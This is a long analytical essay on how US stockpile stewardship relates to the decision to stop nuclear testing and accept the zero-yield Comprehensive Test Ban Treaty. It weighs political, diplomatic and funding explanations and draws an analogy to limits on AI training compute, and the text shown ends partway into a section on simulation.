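# Stockpile Stewardship and the Nuclear Test Ban: Did Simulation Let the United States Stop Testing, and Does the Case Carry Over to Limits on AI Compute?

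## The test ban, the programme that replaced testing, and the claim to be examined

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. By then the United States had carried out more nuclear tests than all other countries combined, and it signed on the first day. Its weapons laboratories had told the government that they could keep existing warheads reliable without exploding any. They would inspect the weapons as they aged, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate the rest on computers. This programme is called stockpile stewardship, and whether it explains the American signature is disputed.

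The United States has accepted the ban only in a limited sense. It signed the treaty and has not conducted a test explosion since September 1992, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force. The two facts to explain are therefore the signature and the halt in testing.

### What the tests were for

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 1,054 tests, including 28 joint tests with Britain. Sixty-three of the tests set off more than one device at once, which brings the total number of detonations to 1,149. The department gives each detonation a main purpose.

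By far the largest group, 890 detonations, is classed as "weapons related", which means the tests gathered data on the devices themselves. New designs came out of this work. In May 1951 a test called George produced the first thermonuclear explosion, and sixteen days later another, Item, was the first trial of boosting, which puts fusion fuel inside a fission bomb to raise its yield. A modern thermonuclear warhead has a fission stage, the primary, whose explosion sets off a second stage. The "weapons related" heading also covers tests of whether warheads already in service still worked. The department's tables do not separate these from tests of new designs. This distinction matters because a government that only wants to keep its old warheads loses much less from a ban than one that wants new ones.

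Another 88 detonations were safety experiments to find out whether a weapon would produce a nuclear yield if its conventional explosive went off by accident. In Project 56, a series in Nevada in 1955 and 1956, two of the four devices had no yield, one had a yield equivalent to 36 grams of TNT, and the last had a yield of one ton. A safety experiment in September 1957 produced 300 tons.

The military used another 100 detonations to study what nuclear explosions do to equipment. For a test called Diamond Sculls, in July 1972, engineers built a tapering pipe 2,000 feet long inside a Nevada mountain. Radiation from the bomb travelled down it to chambers full of hardware, and fast-closing doors then shut out the debris. Of the remaining detonations, 36 were part of a programme for civil uses such as excavation, seven were part of a programme called Vela Uniform, and the rest were British.

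Tests also trained people, though this does not appear in any table. A designer predicted how a device would behave, and measurements of the explosion showed how accurate the prediction was. Computers can repeat the calculation, but they cannot so easily show the designer where it was wrong. George Miller, who ran defence work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American design laboratories, made a similar point when members of Congress asked whether reliability required testing. He and his coauthors answered that question, then insisted that there were other very important reasons to test.

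The United States had slowed its testing long before it stopped. It carried out 96 tests of its own in 1962 and six in 1992. The last, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a joint test with Britain called Icecap was nearly ready when the halt began but never took place.

### What the treaty bans and what it leaves legal

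Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The words "any other" extend the ban to civil explosions, which could otherwise have served as cover for military ones.

The article does not define a nuclear explosion. American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble, according to the US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The line between what is permitted and what is banned comes from an understanding among the main negotiating states, known as zero yield. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the State Department as saying that the treaty rules out "any test that produces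 a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

The meaning of that wording depends on how a chain reaction grows. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Suppose each round of splitting causes 0.9 times as many splits in the next. After fifty rounds, the reaction has shrunk to about half a per cent of its starting size. If the figure is 1.1 instead, the reaction has grown more than a hundredfold. A shrinking reaction is called subcritical and a growing one supercritical. The legal boundary lies between the two, however little energy the reaction releases.

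The test ban permits subcritical experiments. Scientists shock or compress plutonium with conventional explosive, in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and measure how the metal behaves. Drell, Dyson and colleagues reviewed the first two that the laboratories planned under the ban, Holog and Rebound, both underground in Nevada, in *Subcritical Experiments* (1997).

A hydronuclear test just crosses the line into a growing chain reaction, but the device blows itself apart before the reaction gets far. Cochran and Paine (1994), in *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban*, conceded that the term had no agreed definition, and described such a test as one that releases too little nuclear energy to make the core explode "like a bomb". An official at a White House (1995) briefing said that for eighteen months of negotiation Washington had wanted to ban every test with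 a nuclear yield except hydronuclear tests. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2012) puts the American limit on their yield at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The United States dropped the exception in August 1995.

A great deal of work that stops short of a nuclear explosion remains legal. The commentary from the Federation of American Scientists lists computer modelling, experiments with pulsed reactors and pulsed power machines, research on explosives and plutonium, subcritical experiments, and laser fusion, in which lasers heat a pellet of fuel a few millimetres across until it releases a burst of fusion energy. Laser fusion releases nuclear energy by any ordinary reading, but the American argument for allowing it goes back to a 1975 statement that a burst small enough for a vessel to contain does not count as a nuclear explosive device.

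On the American reading, the treaty also lets a party design, develop, build and modify nuclear weapons and replace their parts, so long as it does not explode them. A party may also prepare for a test. Some negotiators proposed banning preparations, but the United States opposed this, partly because it wanted to keep the ability to resume testing. The treaty therefore forbids the most convincing way to find out whether new warheads work, but not the warheads themselves. India cited the freedom to do laboratory work as one of its reasons for rejecting the text.

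Article IX of the treaty, quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), also lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized its supreme interests". When President Clinton committed the United States to zero yield, he attached six conditions, known as the safeguards. The first, according to a White House fact sheet, was a stewardship programme able to ensure high confidence in the warheads. Another kept open the option of using this withdrawal clause.

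### From the moratorium to 2026

The dates below follow the U.S. Department of Energy, the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1992 | Congress passes a moratorium on underground tests, and President George H. W. Bush signs it reluctantly |
| July 1993 | Clinton extends the moratorium; later that year a directive sets policy for stockpile stewardship |
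| May 1995 | Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extend it without limit and call for a finished test ban by the end of 1996 |
| 11 August 1995 | Clinton announces that the United States will seek a zero-yield ban |
| 10 September 1996 | The UN General Assembly approves the treaty by 158 votes to 3 |
| 24 September 1996 | The treaty opens for signature; the United States and 70 other countries sign |
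| May 1998 | India tests, and Pakistan follows within weeks |
| 13 October 1999 | The US Senate rejects the treaty, with 48 for, 51 against and one voting "present" |
| November 2023 | Russia revokes its ratification |
| October 2025 | President Trump says that the United States will test "on an equal basis" with others |

The 1992 law prohibited American tests after 30 September 1996, but the prohibition would lapse if a foreign state tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so the American halt now rests on presidential policy.

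The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear technology, ratify it. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga in July 2026, according to the treaty organisation's fact sheet (CTBTO, 2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty either.

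Sources disagree about how far a signature binds a state in the meantime. The Energy Department's history says the treaty is not legally binding on the United States because the Senate never approved it. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, holds that international law obliges every signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that a test explosion would do so. States have mostly behaved as though the second view were right. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. North Korea conducted all the tests of this century.

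That restraint looked less secure in late 2026. The United States had accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, which both deny. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) noted in October that nobody had independently confirmed the charge. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported the UN disarmament chief's warning that any new test could set off an arms race.

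### The claim as an inequality

The claim at issue is that a leading power accepts a ban more readily when it holds a good substitute for the banned activity. A substitute here means a permitted activity that delivers some of what the banned one delivered. For the United States, stewardship was the substitute and the ban stopped test explosions. The condition for accepting can then take this form:

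(value of the banned activity) × (share the substitute cannot replace) + (cost of the substitute) < (benefit of others' restraint)

The left side is what the leader gives up and pays. The right side is what it gains because its rivals stop too.

In an invented example, testing is worth 100 to the leader and rivals' restraint is worth 40. With no substitute for testing, the leader would lose the whole 100, so it refuses the bargain. If a programme costing 15 replaces 80 per cent of the value of testing, the leader loses only 20. Adding the cost makes 35, which is less than 40, so the leader accepts. If the programme replaces only 60 per cent, the total is 55 and the leader refuses. With these figures, the substitute must replace more than 75 per cent of the value of testing for the leader to accept.

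If we change one invented number, so that testing is worth only 30 to the leader, the leader will accept the ban without a substitute, because 30 is less than 40. It might still build the programme, and its officials might still say that the programme made the ban possible. This is the main difficulty with the American case. The United States had run more than a thousand tests and had lost its Cold War opponent, so it may not have valued another test very highly. It had a substitute and accepted the ban, which is compatible with the claim but equally compatible with the substitute having made no difference.

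The terms also depend on one another. If rivals have equally good substitutes, a ban on explosions restrains them less and the right side shrinks. A leading country would therefore prefer a substitute that its rivals lack. The value of testing also depends on its purpose. Stewardship might replace nearly all the testing a government needs to keep old warheads, but far less of what it needs to build new ones.

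The same reasoning can apply to artificial intelligence. A compute cap is a legal limit on the hardware a developer may accumulate or on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reach the same performance with less compute. Progress could therefore continue under a cap, and better algorithms might replace additional compute for AI developers as stewardship replaced testing for the weapons laboratories.

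### Four explanations of American acceptance

The explanation that gives the claim its force is that **the substitute worked**, or at least that the people deciding in 1995 expected it to, since stewardship was then two years old and largely a plan. If this explanation is right, technical advice should have come before the decision and influenced it, acceptance of the ban should weaken if confidence in the warheads falls, and nuclear states without a comparable programme should hold out against a ban. These predictions can be checked against dated advice, the laboratories' assessments and comparisons between countries. The timing of one report fits the first prediction well. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined whether tests at various yields would add to confidence in the warheads. Its report, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), is dated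 3 August 1995, eight days before Clinton announced his decision. In his speech, *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), Clinton described the safeguards as the conditions on which the United States would join. His opponents also argued about the substitute. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* maintained that no one could keep the stockpile reliable without testing, so the ban amounted to unilateral disarmament. Both sides plainly thought the quality of the substitute was worth arguing about, though a good public argument for a decision need not be the reason for it.

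A less flattering account holds that **the laboratories were paid to agree**. They stood to lose their central activity, and senators would listen to their directors, so a large new programme kept them busy and well funded. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*, a review by a local critic of the laboratories, argues from JASON's own work that JASON treated "compensation" for the loss of testing as the basic principle of the plan. The group also refused to regard JASON as independent, because many members, including the chairman Sidney Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. On this account, the cost of the substitute in the inequality is a loss to the taxpayer but a gain to the laboratories, whose consent the president needs. If the account is right, money should have gone to projects that pleased the laboratories whether or not old warheads needed them, and the directors'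 support should have followed promises of funding. Budgets and the record of the bargaining can test these predictions, but they may not separate this explanation cleanly from the first, since a programme that works also has to pay the people who run it.

Or perhaps Washington wanted the treaty mainly because **the ban held others further back**. The Arms Control Association counts 715 Soviet tests, 210 French, and 45 each for Britain and China, all below the American total. It also cites a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, which judged that even experienced nuclear states could probably not field weapons outside their test experience without several more multi-kiloton explosions. A freeze would therefore keep the country with the most test data ahead. In October 1999, Clinton said the treaty would freeze weapons development around the world while the United States enjoyed an overwhelming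 advantage (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 1999). He was trying to win over a sceptical Senate, so the remark is weak evidence of his motives four years earlier. In 2025, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, made a similar argument, that renewed American testing would let Russia and China catch up, and Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found other specialists who agreed. If this explanation is right, the leader would accept even a mediocre substitute for testing, and countries behind it would resist the ban or hurry to finish their tests first. We can check it against those countries' behaviour and technical estimates of what they could not do without testing.

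**Diplomacy and Congress may also have already settled the matter**. Clinton's 1999 remarks hint at this, since he said that the treaty asked other nations "to do what we have already decided to do ourselves". If the United States was not going to test anyway, it gave up very little by signing a treaty. It was also under diplomatic pressure. The five recognised nuclear powers had used the promise of a test ban to help win the permanent extension of the NPT in May 1995, and CTBTO's *20 years since Clinton announced a true zero-yield CTBT* (2015) recalls that the zero-yield decision seemed crucial to meeting the accompanying 1996 deadline. If this explanation is right, American decisions should have followed votes and conferences rather than technical results, and officials should have treated stewardship as a way of living with an outcome they could not easily change. The order of events gives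 it some support, since Congress imposed the moratorium in the autumn of 1992, over Bush's objections, and the stewardship directive came only in 1993. That is strong evidence about why testing stopped, but weaker evidence about why Clinton chose zero in August 1995, when he could have held out for tests of four pounds.

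## What the record of the American decision shows, 1992–1996

The United States stopped testing nearly three years before it decided what kind of treaty it wanted. The surviving evidence from those years is a law, a press briefing, a declassified letter and two JASON reports. The rest comes from later accounts by participants, most of whom had something to defend.

### The 1992 law and its fifteen tests

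Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, traces the moratorium that Congress passed in 1992 to a campaign that grew after 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and American peace groups demanded that Washington do the same. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted by 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate did not agree to them. In 1992 the Senate voted for a halt by 68 to 26. The sponsors, Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, had attached their amendment to a spending bill that was awkward for President Bush to veto because it included money for Texas, his home state. Cortright may give the campaigners too much credit, because he wanted to persuade readers that campaigning could protect the moratorium, but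 the votes are a matter of record.

The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment suspended tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996, three of them for Britain. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes strict terms for these tests. A safety test had to try a specific new safety feature in an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security. The legislators cared enough about reliability to permit a last round of tests, but they did not make the halt depend on a simulation programme, because none existed.

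### O'Leary's review

The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates defence policy in the White House, prepared a plan for Clinton to use the whole allowance. The plan gave six tests each to Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American warheads. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, had to approve it. She was a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons, and she astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments before deciding.

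Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had written a paper against further tests, was one of the people she heard. He published two accounts of the review. The earlier one, *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (von Hippel, 1995), dates it to May 1993. George Miller of Livermore and John Immele of Los Alamos presented the proposed tests, accompanied by their directors, John Nuckolls and Siegfried Hecker. Al Narath came from Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, which makes the warheads' electronic controls. Victor Reis, then head of research at the Pentagon, also attended. The outsiders were von Hippel, the physicist Sidney Drell, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore designer who had written reports for supporters of a ban.

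Miller listed the purposes of the tests in a 2019 email to von Hippel. Some would have tried insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident, in warheads suitable for the Navy. Others would have checked each warhead type in service, explored designs that had more margin for error and were easier to manufacture, filled gaps in knowledge of the physics, or studied devices that a new nuclear state might build. Little of this met the terms of the law. The Navy had vetoed the explosive, which could make its warheads heavier and shorten the range of its missiles, and the laboratories did not appear to have a specific concern about any weapon.

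Von Hippel therefore thought the technical case extremely weak, and O'Leary refused the tests. His judgement deserves somewhat less weight because he had argued for refusal in the discussion and is the source for her reasons. Miller's list still supports him, since Miller was one of the people who had asked for the tests.

The political arguments in the meeting favoured testing. Drell thought Clinton would have to grant the tests to win the laboratory directors' support when a treaty reached the Senate. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too. Drell's argument shows that people were already discussing what Clinton would have to give the directors for their support, and at that stage they expected it to be tests.

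Von Hippel later heard that the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed O'Leary, and that Clinton sided with her. In a radio address on 3 July 1993, Clinton conceded that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability. But he judged that they would do more harm than good, because they would undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. He promised only to "explore other means" of keeping confidence in the warheads.

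In July 1993, Clinton warned that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for new tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested on 5 October, but the United States did not resume testing. The stewardship programme was then only months old, so its success cannot have been the reason for Clinton's restraint.

### The funding bargain

O'Leary's refusal threatened the laboratories with the loss of their central activity. In an account published 26 years after the meeting, von Hippel recalled Narath telling her, in effect, that if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as they had for testing, "we could see it your way". Von Hippel did not mention the remark in his 1995 account, but he traced the costly stewardship programme to the same meeting and described its purpose as maintaining the laboratories' competence and funding.

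The money is easier to establish. When von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993, Robert Bell, who ran defence policy at the National Security Council, was holding the budget office to a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons work. The laboratories were to have great freedom in spending it. Each director also named the investments his laboratory would need if he was to support a test ban. Los Alamos wanted a machine to take X-ray films of implosions, and Sandia wanted a microsystems complex. Von Hippel learned of these two requests in 2019 from another physicist, Richard Garwin. Livermore's project was the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser for fusion experiments. Some officials had thought Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and in von Hippel's view the laser saved it.

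Reis presents the plan for stockpile stewardship as a technical strategy in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). He moved to the Energy Department in August 1993 to run its weapons programme, and worked out the plan with six senior people from the three laboratories. They assumed that the stockpile would shrink to between 1,500 and 5,000 weapons of much the same types. The laboratories would then need to understand a nuclear explosion well enough to find and correct faults as the weapons aged, and to advise the president if testing became necessary. The team recommended the three facilities because they would help the laboratories gain that understanding, and because running them would show other countries that American weapons scientists were still competent.

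This account and von Hippel's largely agree on the facts. Reis and colleagues put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had needed, and add that there would be no "peace dividend". In an interview in *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), Reis said that the laboratories were sceptical at first but willing to try "if resources were available". Reis and von Hippel disagree about motive. Neither is neutral, since Reis built the stewardship programme and von Hippel had long campaigned against the tests that the laboratories wanted.

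A facility that benefited a laboratory but did little for old warheads would support von Hippel's reading, and the laser is the closest example. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), JASON's November 1994 review of the plan, called the laser the most scientifically valuable of the proposed projects, largely because it would advance fusion research and keep good scientists in the field. Its weapons experiments were mainly relevant to a warhead's second stage, but the reliability of the first stage, or primary, is the greater concern. However, Congress had ordered the Energy Department to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Keeping good scientists was part of that task, so the laser does not show whether von Hippel's reading is correct.

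The Los Alamos Study Group's charge about "compensation" also rests on the 1994 report, which says that better diagnostics and computers will compensate for the end of underground testing. In the report, "compensate" refers to making up for lost data. *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (Mello 1995), by the group's reviewer, points out that he was making a pun.

His complaint about the questions put to JASON is stronger. The Energy Department asked whether the programme would advance science, maintain skills and support confidence in the warheads. It did not ask which projects were necessary, or whether a small staff that inspected old warheads and rebuilt them as needed would be enough. JASON did show some independence, since it withheld approval from two further machines the laboratories were considering. But its finding that a strong programme was "an essential component" of a test ban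 is little evidence of how large the programme had to be.

### How large an explosion to allow

Inside the Clinton administration, officials argued for two years over how much nuclear yield a "comprehensive" test ban could permit. In the spring of 1993, most of the security agencies agreed on allowing explosions of up to one kiloton. Someone leaked the proposal to *The Washington Post*, and senators who had worked for the moratorium sent Clinton a stiff letter, which ended the proposal, according to von Hippel.

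The next proposal was to allow hydronuclear tests, which have yields below four pounds, and von Hippel accepts part of the blame for it. He had suggested in O'Leary's meetings that they could provide the information sought from the few tests that seemed at all justified. The United States then sought an exemption for them in the treaty negotiations. By August 1994, according to Paine and Cochran's *Hydronuclear Testing and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (1994), senior Pentagon officials also wanted to begin an extensive series of them during the moratorium. Paine and Cochran were campaigning against the idea and relied on unnamed officials, but anyone could check their legal point that the 1992 law made no provision for such a series and Congress would have had to amend it.

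In the spring of 1995 the laboratory directors went to Omaha, the headquarters of the military command responsible for strategic nuclear weapons, to explain what they could learn from tests at each yield. In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Hecker recalled six years later that the laboratories could do most of what the existing weapons required at one kiloton, because they knew how to extrapolate to higher yields. Tests became less useful below that yield. Los Alamos believed it could learn important things about safety even from a four-pound yield, but Livermore was less convinced. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller 2025), the man who had presented Livermore's tests in 1993 calls hydronuclear tests unreasonably costly for the data they provide.

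Most people at Omaha favoured a limit of a few hundred tons. The Pentagon went on to propose 500 tons, because an explosion of about that size is large enough to ignite the boost gas, the fusion fuel inside the primary, and to show how it begins to burn. Designers can extrapolate from that with some confidence to the primary's full yield.

In their 1995 report for JASON, Drell and colleagues found that the proposed tests would be of lasting use only if they continued for as long as the weapons did. For example, a 500-ton test of a primary in 2000 would give no direct evidence about a replacement built in 2010 by a different manufacturing process. Continued testing would turn the comprehensive ban into a treaty that only limited the size of explosions. JASON also warned that a very serious fault might call for a test of more than ten kilotons, more than twenty times the yield the Pentagon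 was asking for.

JASON gave a higher priority to stewardship and to widening each primary's performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield expected of it and the lowest yield needed. Some of this work was simple, such as adjusting the amount of boost gas or refilling it more often. JASON was already confident in the warheads in 1995 because of more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types. The laboratories had not yet built most of the new facilities and computers when the United States decided to stop testing, so past tests were a large part of why it could stop. JASON also assumed that the United States would design no new weapons, which had been policy since 1992.

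Lieutenant Colonel Leo Florick, the author of *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (1996), had been an adviser on atomic weapons at the Pentagon and thought zero yield was a mistake. By his account, in the last round of argument the Departments of State and Defense and the laboratories wanted to allow low-yield experiments, while the Energy Department's headquarters and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted zero yield.

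| Yield allowed | Who wanted it | What the United States would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Most security agencies, spring 1993 | Most of what existing warheads required, according to Hecker |
| 500 tons | The Pentagon, summer 1995 | Evidence on boosting, but of lasting use only if the tests never ended, according to JASON |
| 4 pounds | American negotiators until August 1995 | At best, confirmation that an accident would cause no nuclear yield, which JASON thought unnecessary |
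| Zero | Energy Department headquarters and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Subcritical and other non-explosive experiments only |

JASON's influence on the decision is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* reported that a panel of scientists and weapons designers had advised the administration the week before, and that Clinton decided on the evening of 10 August. But officials had been debating the question since late May, and Hecker remembered a phone call in the first week of August telling him that the decision was zero. If he had the date right, officials had at most a few days to consider the JASON report, dated 3 August, unless they already knew its contents.

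### Covering the ten-year gap

Bell explained the decision to reporters on 11 August 1995 (*Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy*). He said all the agencies agreed that once the stewardship programme was complete, in about ten years, the United States would not need to test under any condition they could envision. They disagreed about the years before then. The Pentagon feared discovering a fault so fundamental that engineers would have to rework and remanufacture the whole design of an indispensable warhead, and it wanted the treaty to permit a 500-ton test in that event.

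Officials thought they had very little chance of negotiating such a treaty. Clinton addressed the same contingency by saying he would be prepared to invoke the treaty's supreme national interest clause, withdraw, and conduct whatever tests were needed.

The invented figures used earlier to illustrate the leader's bargain can show why this helped. In that example, a programme that costs 15 and replaces 80 per cent of the value of testing leaves the leader 5 ahead. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the programme will replace only 40 per cent, which would leave the leader 35 behind. On average the leader then loses 3 by joining (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 35), so it refuses. If it has a right to withdraw, it can go back to testing when the programme fails. It then loses its rivals' restraint but has wasted only the 15. The average becomes a gain of 1 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15), so the leader joins even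 though the substitute is unfinished.

The military still had to believe the programme would probably work. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called in the three laboratory directors before making his recommendation. By Hecker's account, the general asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not say yes, but also could not promise the weapons would stay reliable without tests. Hecker believed that if the directors had said yes, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing.

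Reis told Spivey that he had suggested the question himself, and he remembered it as whether the directors thought they could maintain the stockpile without testing. That is harder to affirm, because a director who could not show that tests were necessary might also be unable to promise success without them. This was Hecker's position.

Clinton's written statement was more certain than Hecker's answer. Clinton said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that "we can meet the challenge" of maintaining the deterrent without tests. Weeks earlier, Hecker had told Congress that testing was the easiest and best way to keep the weapons reliable. Hecker agreed to support the president but asked officials not to portray him as an advocate of the treaty, and he recalled his position as "I accept it, but I do not promote it."

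Accounts also differ on how united the government was. Florick wrote that the Energy Department's headquarters overruled the laboratories, whereas Bell described the final recommendation as unanimous and denied that any side had lost. Both could be right if the doubters dropped their objections once Clinton offered them the safeguards.

### The six safeguards

The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) makes the treaty conditional on six things:

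1. A stewardship programme, with a broad range of continuing experiments, that ensures high confidence in the active stockpile.
2. Modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes that attract and keep weapons scientists.
3. The basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
4. Research to improve monitoring of the treaty.
5. Intelligence on other countries' arsenals and nuclear programmes.
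6. An understanding that the president would be prepared to withdraw, in consultation with Congress, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to the deterrent.

Monitoring and intelligence guard against cheating by other countries. The other four conditions concern American warheads, and they depend on one another. The stewardship programme is supposed to make tests unnecessary, but it also produces the evidence that would show if they were needed again. The government needs scientists who understand the weapons to judge that evidence. If those scientists lose confidence in an important warhead, the president can withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawing would achieve little unless the United States had kept the ability to test.

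Clinton added a yearly certification of the stockpile. Previously, a laboratory director had certified a weapon only once, when it entered service. Hecker had warned that a future director would find it very hard to tell the president, unprompted, that he had lost confidence in a warhead. Hecker recalled that Shalikashvili's solution was to ask the directors every year whether they still had confidence in the weapons.

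Hecker endorsed Clinton's assurance about the stockpile on condition that the safeguards were part of the policy. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped secure the laboratories' consent, but weaker evidence that they caused Clinton to want the treaty. Hecker pointed out that governments normally attach safeguards to such agreements. When the United States accepted the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, for example, it promised to keep Pacific islands ready in case it needed to resume testing. Hecker also expected that any president would find it exceedingly difficult to use the new withdrawal provision.

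The decision in turn influenced the programme. After the announcement, Reis took the directors to Congress and the White House budget office to argue that a government that wanted both a test ban and reliable bombs would have to pay for them. Hecker thought this helped to secure the programme.

### The treaty deadline, France and Congress

Clinton gave his reasons for choosing zero in a secret letter to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, which the State Department cabled to Moscow late on 10 August. The text is now public in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995). The letter opens with the NPT extension and the 1996 deadline for a test ban. Clinton wrote that missing the deadline would carry a real risk of undermining the NPT. Russia wanted to allow experiments with yields of up to ten tons. Clinton argued that states without nuclear weapons would see such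 an exception as discriminatory and refuse to sign, and that if the treaty gave every country the same right, states outside the NPT could use it to advance their weapons. Stewardship appears only towards the end, among the conditions for American entry.

Clinton chose arguments for his letter that might persuade Yeltsin, and these did not include the reliability of American warheads. Unlike the technical debate, though, the letter explains why the United States gave up so small an exception. Clinton acknowledged complaints that a four-pound limit would give the Americans a unilateral advantage. Chinese and Russian officials had told von Hippel informally that their weapons designers would accept zero more easily than four pounds, perhaps because they thought the Americans could learn much more from such small tests. Allowing this exception also invited demands for larger ones. France wanted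 to allow several hundred tons, according to IEER, and China wanted a similar limit if the treaty had any exceptions. By giving up tests that JASON considered of little value, the United States improved its chance of getting every other country to stop testing.

France affected the timing. Bell told reporters that the administration had waited for the NPT extension and the election of a new French president before it began serious discussion in late May. On 10 August, France announced that it was ready to accept zero, though it still planned a last series of tests in the Pacific. Clinton made his decision that night. The French announcement removed one of the main objections to zero, but it cannot explain the debate itself, which had begun more than two months earlier.

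Congress had less direct influence in 1995 than in 1993. During O'Leary's review, Democrats held large majorities in both houses, and the laboratories would have struggled to win congressional support for their tests. Republicans won control in the 1994 elections. Florick noted that only two of the 24 senators who signed a letter urging Clinton to support a complete ban were Republicans. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the directors' consent mattered more to Clinton in 1995 than in 1993. However, the 1992 law was still in force and was an obstacle to any long series of low-yield tests.

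### Which explanation the record supports

Politics and diplomacy best explain why the United States stopped testing. Congress voted for the halt before stewardship existed, and Clinton later extended it, arguing that the diplomatic harm from more tests outweighed their technical value.

It takes two of the explanations together to account for the choice of zero in 1995. Clinton wanted it for diplomatic reasons, and the military and the laboratories did not oppose him because they expected a working substitute for testing. The evidence that the substitute mattered is fairly good, since Bell described the agencies' agreement about stewardship on the day of the announcement and Hecker later gave a similar account of the private discussions. However, both had an interest in presenting the decision as technically sound. The agencies were also accepting a forecast that the substitute would work,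 backed by decades of test data and a right to withdraw.

The settlement certainly included money for the laboratories. The programme's architect and one of its critics both report level funding and a large facility for each laboratory. The claim that the directors gave their consent in return for money rests mainly on von Hippel's memory of one remark by Narath, who ran the laboratory least affected by the end of testing. Florick had similar suspicions. He put the cost of stewardship at $70 billion over 20 years, and he noted that the government had kept weapons physics at Livermore although an official commission had recommended concentrating it at Los Alamos. He wrote that a sceptic might see that decision as compensation for military base closures in northern California, but he produced no document to show that it was.

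The record only partly supports the idea that Washington wanted to hold other countries back. In his letter, Clinton worries about weapons advances by states outside the NPT, but neither the letter nor Bell's briefing mentions preserving an American lead over Russia or China. Clinton was unlikely to raise that aim in a letter to Yeltsin, and Bell had good reason to avoid it when speaking to reporters. Clinton's statements and his advisers' recollections also don't show what he would have done if the three directors had told Shalikashvili that they had to test.

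## How computers and laboratory experiments stand in for a nuclear test

The laboratories built most of the equipment that replaced testing only after Clinton chose zero yield in 1995. How that equipment works explains why the directors thought the plan could succeed, and why the plan suited the United States better than it would have suited a country that had conducted few tests.

In an underground test, designers set off a complete device and learned at once whether its parts worked together. The general sequence is public. Electrical signals fire detonators, which set off conventional explosive around a plutonium core called the pit. The explosive compresses the pit until a chain reaction begins, and fusion in the boost gas raises the yield. X-rays from this first stage, called the primary, then fill a casing and drive the second stage. A serious fault at any step would change the measured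 yield.

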